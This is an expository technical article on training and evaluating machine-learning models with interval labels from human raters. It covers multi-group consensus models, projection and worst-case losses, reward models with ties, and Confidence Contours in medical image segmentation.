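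If the five raters at the start of this section have equal proficiency and no biases, their consensus interval is [0.36, 0.54], which is close to the mean bounds but which none of them accepts. If their ratings of other comments had given the three mild raters a proficiency of 2 and the other two 0.5, the consensus interval would be [0.14, 0.28], and those other two would have almost no influence on it.

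The model works well for a project that wants to know what a group with a shared language means by "often". But a team that collects intervals to preserve disagreement shouldn't take low proficiency as a sign of poor work without checking.

### Models with several consensus groups

A model can have more than one consensus, as *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) showed for single scores. In its model, each rater belongs to one of several groups, and each group has its own consensus for every item. Proficiency measures how closely a rater follows the consensus of their own group. The interval model's biases were taken from this model and work the same way.

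The analyst has to set the number of groups in advance, but the correlations between raters provide a clue. If *X*ᵢ stands for rater *i*'s scores across all items and *T*ᵢ for the consensus of that rater's group, the model implies that

$$\rho(X_i,X_j)=\rho(X_i,T_i)\,\rho(X_j,T_j)\,\rho(T_i,T_j)$$

Suppose that every rater's scores correlate at 0.9 with their group's consensus, and that the two groups' consensuses correlate at 0.2 with each other. Two raters from the same group then correlate at 0.81, and two from different groups at 0.16. Two careless raters whose scores correlate at only 0.2 with the consensus correlate at 0.04 with each other. A team can therefore check whether the raters with low proficiency agree among themselves. If they do, they are probably a minority with its own standard and not just inattentive.

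Anders and colleagues use factor analysis to count the groups of raters. In simulated data from three groups of 15 raters, three factors stood out. They then fit the model and check whether data simulated from it show the same pattern as the real data. The count can be too low in extreme cases. When two groups rank all items in exactly opposite order, as in the example with swearing and sneers, a single factor explains all the correlations, and the second group shows up only in the negative signs.

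In their 2025 paper on the interval model, Kloft and colleagues briefly acknowledge that it assumes a single shared consensus for each item, while in some applications several unknown groups may each have their own. They cite the earlier model for single scores but did not build or test a version with several groups for intervals. In principle, that version would need a separate consensus location and width for each group. If it assigned the five raters to the correct groups and treated the members of each group as equally proficient and unbiased, it would give [0.13, 0.26] for the three mild raters and [0.76, 0.90] for the other two.

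Modeling several groups of raters would still leave some problems. In the model of Anders and colleagues, a rater belongs to the same group for all items, but someone may agree with one group about swearing and another about religion. A rater who disagrees with everyone else can't form a group and still looks unreliable. Each rater may also have rated too few items. Kloft and colleagues recommend more than 20 items per rater for estimating proficiency, whereas each worker in *Judgment Sieve* rated only ten, and finding groups as well would probably require more.

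A project can avoid part of the problem by using only control items to identify careless raters, then computing the coverage function from the intervals of the raters who pass. These raters would keep their full weight, however unusual their views on the other items are.

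## Training a model on interval labels

A team that trains a model on intervals doesn't have to combine them first. Each rater's interval can be a separate training example, as long as the loss can compare a prediction with a pair of bounds. The usual choice is the *projection loss*. It is zero when the prediction lies inside the interval and otherwise grows with the distance to the nearest bound. For a prediction *f* and an interval from *l* to *u*, the absolute version is

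$$\pi(f,l,u)=\max(0,\,l-f)+\max(0,\,f-u)$$

The squared version squares both terms. If a rater marks 3–5, predictions of 3.1 and 4.9 have zero loss, while a prediction of 7 has a loss of 2 in the absolute version and 4 in the squared one.

*Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations* (2013) gives the general form of this loss for any set of candidate values. The loss compares the prediction only with the candidate that fits it best, so training finds both a model and the most plausible candidate in each set. The method therefore treats the sets as disjunctive, with one right value in each. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Learning* (2022) illustrates the benefit with a photo of a caracal. One person labels it "feline" and another "tufted ears", which would also fit an owl. Neither label names the animal, but the total loss is zero only for animals that fit both, as a caracal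 does.

The loss is still in use. *SITAR* (2026), a measure of the distortion caused by speech-recognition errors, uses the squared version as one of three terms in its training objective, along with the squared distance to an exact score. It takes its intervals from a grid that divides up the scale, not from raters.

### Recovering one true value from many intervals

In *Weakly Supervised Regression with Interval Targets*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) imagine a computer that proposes random intervals and a person who says whether each contains the right value. Only the intervals that do are kept. Whether a model trained on them can learn the right values depends on the *ambiguity degree*, *λ*, which is the highest probability with which any particular wrong value falls inside an interval that contains the right one. Cheng and colleagues require *λ* < 1, because if some wrong value always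 appears with the right one, no amount of data makes it possible to distinguish them.

Suppose the person in a photo was 38 and the intervals are at most 30 years wide. Under the model's assumptions, the wrong age of 43 lies in (1 − 5/30)², or 69%, of the intervals that contain 38. Ten independent intervals of this kind all contain 43 only about 3% of the time, so a model whose prediction must lie in all ten will rarely predict 43. In practice, each photo has only one interval, so the other intervals come from photos with similar features. Strictly, *λ* is still 1 in this example if age is continuous, because ages extremely close to 38 lie in almost every interval. The argument still holds as long as each wrong age falls outside some of the intervals.

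Cheng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, minimizing the absolute projection loss gives the same model as training on exact values. The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to get every value right. They tested the method with computer-generated intervals on nine datasets, including two of portraits of people whose ages were known. On one of these, AgeDB, with intervals up to 70 years wide, which implies an average of about 47, the model's predictions were off by only 8.9 years on average, compared with 9.5 for the best model trained on midpoints. When the intervals were at most 30 years wide, the two methods were practically equal, at 8.36 and 8.38 years.

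### Smoothness as a substitute for random intervals

In *Learning from Interval Targets*, Pukdee, Ke and Gupta (2025) object that the condition on the ambiguity degree is unlikely to hold in practice. If every interval runs from five years below the true age to five years above it, the interval for a 38-year-old always contains 40, and *λ* is 1. Human raters' intervals are probably closer to this case than to random ones, since someone unsure about a photo will often give much the same interval again.

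Their theory relies on smoothness instead. A model is *m*-Lipschitz if its predictions for any two items differ by at most *m* times the distance between the items' features. Each interval then also restricts the predictions for similar items. Suppose that comment A has the interval [0.2, 0.6], comment B has [0.5, 0.9], and the model's predictions for them can differ by at most 0.1. B's prediction must be at least 0.5, so A's must be at least 0.4, and A's effective interval shrinks to [0.4, 0.6]. Similarly, A's prediction can't exceed 0.6, so B's effective interval shrinks to [0.5, 0.7].

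Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model's average error is at most the average width of these reduced intervals, plus terms that shrink as the dataset grows. More data alone can't remove the width term. A smoother model makes it smaller, but a model that is too smooth can't represent the right values. This limits how smooth a model for text can be, because adding one word can turn a compliment into an insult.

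### Why the worst case ignores the width

Pukdee and colleagues also study a more cautious loss, which compares the prediction with the value in the interval that fits it worst. This value is always the bound further away. Let *c* = (*l* + *u*)/2 be the midpoint and *w* = *u* − *l* the width. If *f* lies at or below the midpoint, the further bound is *u*, and the distance to it is *u* − *f* = (*c* − *f*) + *w*/2. If *f* lies above the midpoint, the distance is *f* − *l* = (*f* − *c*) + *w*/2. In both cases,

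$$\max_{y\in[l,u]}|f-y|=|f-c|+\frac{w}{2}$$

The term *w*/2 doesn't depend on the prediction, so it has no effect on the gradient, which determines how training changes the model. A team that uses this loss therefore pays for two bounds per item but trains only on their midpoint. For example, the intervals [0.4, 0.6] and [0, 1] have the same effect on training, because both have a midpoint of 0.5.

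With squared error, the width does matter. The worst-case loss is (|*f* − *c*| + *w*/2)², where *f* is the prediction, *c* the interval's midpoint and *w* its width. The slope of this loss has size 2|*f* − *c*| + *w*, so a wider interval pulls the prediction harder towards its midpoint, which oddly gives the least certain raters the most influence.

The absolute projection loss differs in having no slope inside the interval. Cheng and colleagues discuss a simpler method that averages the absolute distances to the two bounds. That average equals the projection loss plus *w*/2, so both methods lead to the same model.

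### Results with simulated intervals

Pukdee and colleagues compared the losses on five standard datasets. They drew the interval widths at random, up to roughly the full range of values in each dataset, and put the true value at a random place inside. A third method first trained five models with the projection loss and then trained a new model on their predictions, called pseudo-labels. These are the average errors on new items:

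| Dataset (range of values) | Projection loss | Worst-case loss | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (1–29) | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
| Airfoil (103–141) | 2.46 | 2.65 | 2.42 |
| Concrete (2–83) | 5.75 | 7.34 | 5.43 |
| Housing (7–118) | 5.17 | 6.88 | 5.05 |
| Power plant (420–496) | 3.40 | 3.47 | 3.33 |

On 14 of 18 further datasets, neural networks constrained to be smoother did significantly better than ordinary ones when both were trained with the projection loss.

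When the true value lay near the middle of the interval, the worst-case loss, which amounts to training on midpoints, did best instead. The researchers also extended every interval at each end by half its width. The worst-case loss then performed about as well as before, but the projection loss became less accurate than the worst-case loss. Raters who habitually set the handles too far apart lengthen their intervals in a similar way. Where such habits account for much of the width, as they seem to in some rating tasks, the midpoint may be the safer target even for questions with a right answer.

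A computer had built all these intervals around the true value, so they always contained it. People's intervals often miss the true value, as in the data Park and Budescu analysed. Cheng and colleagues and Pukdee and colleagues both leave such misses to future work.

### Two raters with nothing in common

The assumption that each item has one true value is the more serious problem for subjective labels. Suppose one rater gives a comment a toxicity interval of [0.1, 0.3] and another gives it [0.7, 0.9], and each accepts every value in their own interval and no others. The table shows the two raters' total loss for four possible predictions, and the last column shows how many raters reject each prediction.

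| Prediction | Absolute projection loss | Squared projection loss | Worst-case absolute loss | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 |

The absolute projection loss is equally low anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, because moving the score closer to one interval moves it equally far from the other. The squared loss is lowest at 0.5, which neither rater accepts. Its value there is less than a third of its value at 0.2, which one rater considers right. Training on one score per comment removes the disagreement that the dataset recorded.

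Cheng and colleagues first used the count of rejections as the loss. That count changes only at the bounds, where it jumps, so its slope gives the model no direction in which to improve. They therefore replaced it with the absolute projection loss, and proved that the replacement is harmless when some model can satisfy every interval. No prediction can satisfy both of these raters, and the replacement gives 0.5 a lower loss than 0.2. Even the original loss would not preserve the disagreement. In a divided panel, it is lowest where the most raters' intervals overlap, so it usually favours the larger group.

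The projection loss is useful when the raters' intervals overlap. If five raters answer 1–5, 1–5, 2–6, 3–7 and 3–7, any prediction from 3 to 5 has a loss of zero. A team could use this loss to find values that every rater accepts, and look separately at the items where it stays high. But a high loss can also mean that the model has not learned an item well, so the team would need to check the raters' intervals before attributing the loss to disagreement.

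### Targets that keep both raters

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a model on human raters' scalar intervals with a target designed to keep their disagreement. The case for such targets therefore rests on the mathematics and on experiments with other kinds of data. The table shows what a sufficiently flexible model would learn from the two opposed raters, and from two torn raters who each mark [0.1, 0.9].

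| Target | Raters at [0.1, 0.3] and [0.7, 0.9] | Both raters at [0.1, 0.9] |
|---|---|---|
| One score, squared projection loss | 0.5 | any value from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| One pair of bounds, squared error | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.1, 0.9] |
| Coverage function | 50% inside each interval, 0% between them | 100% from 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Probability distribution | half of the probability in each interval | any distribution from 0.1 to 0.9 |
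| Each rater's own interval | the two original intervals | [0.1, 0.9] for each |

The model can predict both bounds. To stop them from crossing, it can instead predict the lower bound and a width that is always positive. This keeps the ambiguity, but predicting only one interval per item averages the raters, so the opposed pair gets the narrow interval [0.4, 0.6].

*The coverage function.* The model predicts, for each point on the scale, the share of raters who accept it. If *c*ₖ is the actual share at point *k* and *ĉ*ₖ the prediction, a suitable loss is

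$$-\sum_k\left[c_k\log\hat c_k+(1-c_k)\log(1-\hat c_k)\right]$$

Each term is lowest when *ĉ*ₖ = *c*ₖ. Unlike the percentages in a soft label, the outputs needn't add up to 100%, so the model can predict that everyone accepts 3, 4 and 5. A seven-point scale needs only seven outputs. The model doesn't keep track of individual raters, so its outputs can't show whether the people who find one comment harmless also find another harmless.

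Researchers have trained models on distributions of single scores in a similar way. *Beyond Averages* (2025) compared two methods for predicting how raters judge sentence similarity. One fits a truncated bell curve to the scores, and the other predicts a soft label. The soft-label model did better overall after calibration and was notably more accurate on the most ambiguous pairs. A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent raters who split into two camps. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) predicts distributions for continuous ratings of emotion.

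Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, train a language model to put as much probability as possible inside each interval. The loss is −log *P*(*l* ≤ *Y* ≤ *u*), where *Y* is the number the model writes. Adding up the probabilities of all the numbers in the interval one by one would be slow. Because the model writes one digit at a time, the method can instead use the probability of a first digit to cover every number that begins with it. If the interval is 237 to 684, for example, all three-digit numbers that begin with 3, 4 or 5 lie inside it. The method needs to consider later digits only for numbers that begin with 2 or 6, like the bounds.

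For the two opposed raters, this loss is lowest when each interval contains half of the probability and the gap contains none, so it keeps disagreement that the projection loss removes. But it hides partial disagreement. If the raters had marked [0.1, 0.5] and [0.4, 0.9], the best distribution would lie entirely between 0.4 and 0.5, and the model's output would not show that one rater accepts 0.2 and the other 0.8. Yan and colleagues designed the method for measurements with one underlying value, such as rounded laboratory results and the running times of programs stopped early, and tested it only on such data.

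A model can also be trained to predict each rater's interval. If it receives information about the rater, different intervals for the same item no longer conflict, because they belong to different inputs. The loss can be the sum of the errors in the two bounds. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) used rater information to predict single scores. Adding either demographic information or survey answers improved the predictions of individual ratings by 10%. Averaging those predictions improved estimates of the group's rating by 16% over the baseline. Adding an identifier for each rater did not help this model, although an earlier model had done better with identifiers. Identifiers also can't help with new raters, and demographic information can lead the model to treat everyone in a group alike.

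This target preserves the most information but requires the most data. The model has to learn how wide each rater's intervals usually are as well as the rater's standards, and a crowdworker who rates ten items provides little evidence of either.

### Preferences and ties for a reward model

Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers, and intervals can supply these comparisons. If a rater's helpfulness intervals for three answers to the same prompt are 2–4, 3–5 and 6–7, the third answer ranks above the other two, which tie because their intervals overlap. Chen and colleagues used this rule to reconstruct comparisons from ranges.

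*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard way to train on comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ and sets the probability that a rater prefers *i* to *j* at

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

This formula has no room for ties. A common extension adds a constant *k* > 1:

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+k\,e^{r_j}}\qquad P(\text{tie})=(k^2-1)\,P(i\succ j)\,P(j\succ i)$$

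*Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model for generated videos using a Bradley–Terry model with ties and *k* = 5, which means that two answers with equal rewards tie two-thirds of the time. The paper reports that the plain Bradley–Terry model often gives tied pairs clearly different rewards, while the version with ties keeps their rewards close together and still separates the pairs with a clear winner.

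Such training needs human data with ties, which is scarce. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the lack of such data as a limitation and says that collecting it is expensive. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps the share of raters who prefer each answer, and so preserves their disagreement about which is better, but leaves out the comparisons they marked as ties. Intervals would provide both the disagreement and the ties.

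However, using a single reward per answer again merges disagreement between raters with ties. In the formula for ties, *P*(tie) is a constant times the product of the two preference probabilities. One rater who prefers *i* and another who prefers *j* therefore have exactly the same effect on the rewards as one rater who finds them equal, and the loss is lowest when the two rewards are the same. To keep disagreement, the model needs separate rewards for different raters or groups.

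Converting intervals to comparisons also loses information. Because the intervals 2–5 and 5–7 share one value, they count as a tie, just as two identical intervals do. A rater who marks almost the whole scale for every answer produces only ties, even if she thinks some answers are better than others.

### Confidence Contours: inner and outer bounds on images

Researchers in medical imaging have trained models on bounds drawn by people. *Confidence Contours* (Ye, Chen and Zhang, 2023) applies intervals to *segmentation*, the task of marking which pixels of an image belong to a structure such as a lung nodule. Annotators normally draw one outline. For a Confidence Contour, they first outline the region that definitely belongs to the structure, then copy this contour and enlarge it to include everything that possibly belongs. If nothing is unclear, the two contours are identical.

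The study used 400 lung scans on which radiologists had disagreed strongly, and 200 artificial images of blobs with blurred branches. Thirty biology students annotated the scans, and 15 other students annotated the blobs. Each student annotated 40 images with one contour and 40 with two, and three students annotated each image with each method.

After the first 20 images, a pair of contours took an average of 44 seconds per lung scan, compared with 27 seconds for one outline. For the blobs, the times were 45 and 25 seconds. The students found the contours more demanding and more frustrating, but no average workload rating rose by more than 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. Ye and colleagues point out that drawing one pair of contours takes less time than getting outlines from two people, the minimum needed to infer uncertainty from disagreement.

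They then tested how well other people's outlines fit between one person's inner and outer contours. The *representation error* has two parts: the area inside the inner contour that another person's outline excludes, and the area outside the outer contour that that outline includes. Each is a share of the combined area of the two regions compared. The baseline uses one ordinary outline as both contours.

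| Images | Inner error, contours | Outer error, contours | Outer error, one outline | Change in total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung scans | 0.142 | 0.121 | 0.162 | −19.9% |
| Blobs | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.126 | −41.8% |

The contours had significantly lower errors for both parts and both sets of images. But this measure doesn't penalize a wide gap between the inner and outer contours. Someone who left the inner contour empty and drew the outer one around the whole image would have an error of zero. So some of the improvement comes just from drawing two contours, and the measure doesn't test whether the students put them in the best places.

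The area between one person's contours correlated with the disagreement among other people's outlines, at 0.59 for the lung scans and 0.43 for the blobs. In *Goldilocks*, the widths of toxicity ranges had almost no relationship with disagreement. One explanation is that the same blurred branch makes one person hesitate and leads others to different decisions, whereas people can disagree about toxicity without hesitating. But both measures are areas, and larger structures leave more room for both, which could account for part of the correlation.

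The students also agreed more about the inner contours than about ordinary outlines. The average distance between their lines was 17% smaller for the lung scans and 12% smaller for the blobs. The outer contours of the lung scans varied as much as ordinary outlines did, so the students still disagreed about what might belong to a nodule.

To train on the contours, Ye and colleagues gave ordinary segmentation models two outputs, one for each contour, and added up the two losses. They tried 144 configurations of four types of neural network, and trained each once on contours and once on ordinary outlines. The final losses did not differ significantly. This shows that common models can learn such labels with only these changes, but it is weaker evidence that contours are as easy to learn as outlines. The researchers had merged the outlines by majority vote and left the contours separate, so the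 losses they compared measured errors against different kinds of target.

Ye and colleagues also trained models on substitutes for Confidence Contours, which they made from existing outlines. The inner region was the area common to all the outlines, and the outer region was the area covered by any of them. The models learned these substitutes as well as real Confidence Contours, but the outer contours they produced were much smaller. The researchers warn against using such substitutes in place of real contours. Several people's best guesses may all leave out a region that each considers possible.

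Five specialists in medical imaging, four of them physicians, compared the predictions with ordinary outlines and with maps that shade each pixel by the model's uncertainty. They generally found the contours easier to use than the shaded maps, which don't show where to draw the outline. One physician mistook the shading for brightness in the original scan. The specialists were content with one outline when a structure was clear.

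The models predict only one pair of contours per image, even when three people have drawn different ones. As Ye and colleagues note, this pair shows the uncertainty one person might have, not how people differ. Confidence Contours are a successful example of predicting both bounds, but they have the same limitation as the single pair of bounds for the two toxicity raters.

*EAUWSeg* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects similar labels for the opposite purpose, to eliminate uncertainty. Annotators draw one polygon inside a lesion and one around it, which is quicker than tracing the exact edge. The model then learns which pixels between the polygons belong to the lesion. The paper reports better results than with full outlines, for less than 20% of the annotation work. Eliminating the uncertainty between the polygons makes sense if each lesion has one true edge, but with subjective labels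 it would erase the information that the intervals are meant to keep.

### Scoring a model against intervals

Most of the experiments with simulated intervals evaluated models by how far their predictions were from a true value. For subjective labels, a team has to compare predictions with the raters' intervals, and some obvious measures have the same flaw as the projection loss. For the raters at [0.1, 0.3] and [0.7, 0.9], the average distance to the nearest bound makes a prediction of 0.5 look at least as good as 0.2. If the model predicts a single score, a better measure is the share of raters whose intervals contain it, which is zero for 0.5 and one half for 0.2.

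If the model predicts a pair of bounds, scoring it on whether they contain the raters' intervals would reward always predicting the whole scale. The average error in the bounds is the same for [0.4, 0.6], which neither rater accepts, as for [0.1, 0.3], which matches one rater's interval exactly. A score that avoids both problems is the length of the overlap between the predicted interval and a rater's interval, divided by the total length the two cover. Averaged over the raters, it is 0 for [0.4, 0.6], 0.5 for [0.1, 0.3] and 0.2 for the whole scale. But it is 0 whenever the intervals don't overlap, however far apart they are, so the team should also report the average error in the bounds.

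A team can compare a predicted coverage function with the share of new raters who accept each point. With five raters, that share is imprecise, so even a perfect model would make errors. The team can estimate the size of these errors by splitting a larger panel in half and measuring how well one half predicts the other.

When a model predicts a probability distribution, Yan and colleagues calculate the loss as the negative log of the probability inside the interval. A model that puts half of its probability in each of the two raters' intervals has an average loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69. Spreading the probability evenly over the scale gives a loss of 1.61, and putting it all at 0.5 gives an infinite loss. For exact labels, they also use the continuous ranked probability score, which gives a smaller loss when the prediction is closer to the label.

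Tests of reward models need to cover ties. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes questions with several equally valid answers. A model does well if it gives every valid answer a higher reward than every wrong one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the valid answers. A team with interval labels could run a similar test for each rater. When a rater's intervals for two answers don't overlap, the model should give the answer with the higher interval a higher reward. When they do overlap, the difference in reward should be smaller.

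The team should report results for contested items separately, whatever measure it uses, because a model can score well on a dataset of mostly harmless comments while failing completely on the contested ones. It should also test the model on raters whose answers were not used in training. The most useful comparison would be with a model trained on single scores collected on the same budget, since those scores could come from a larger panel.
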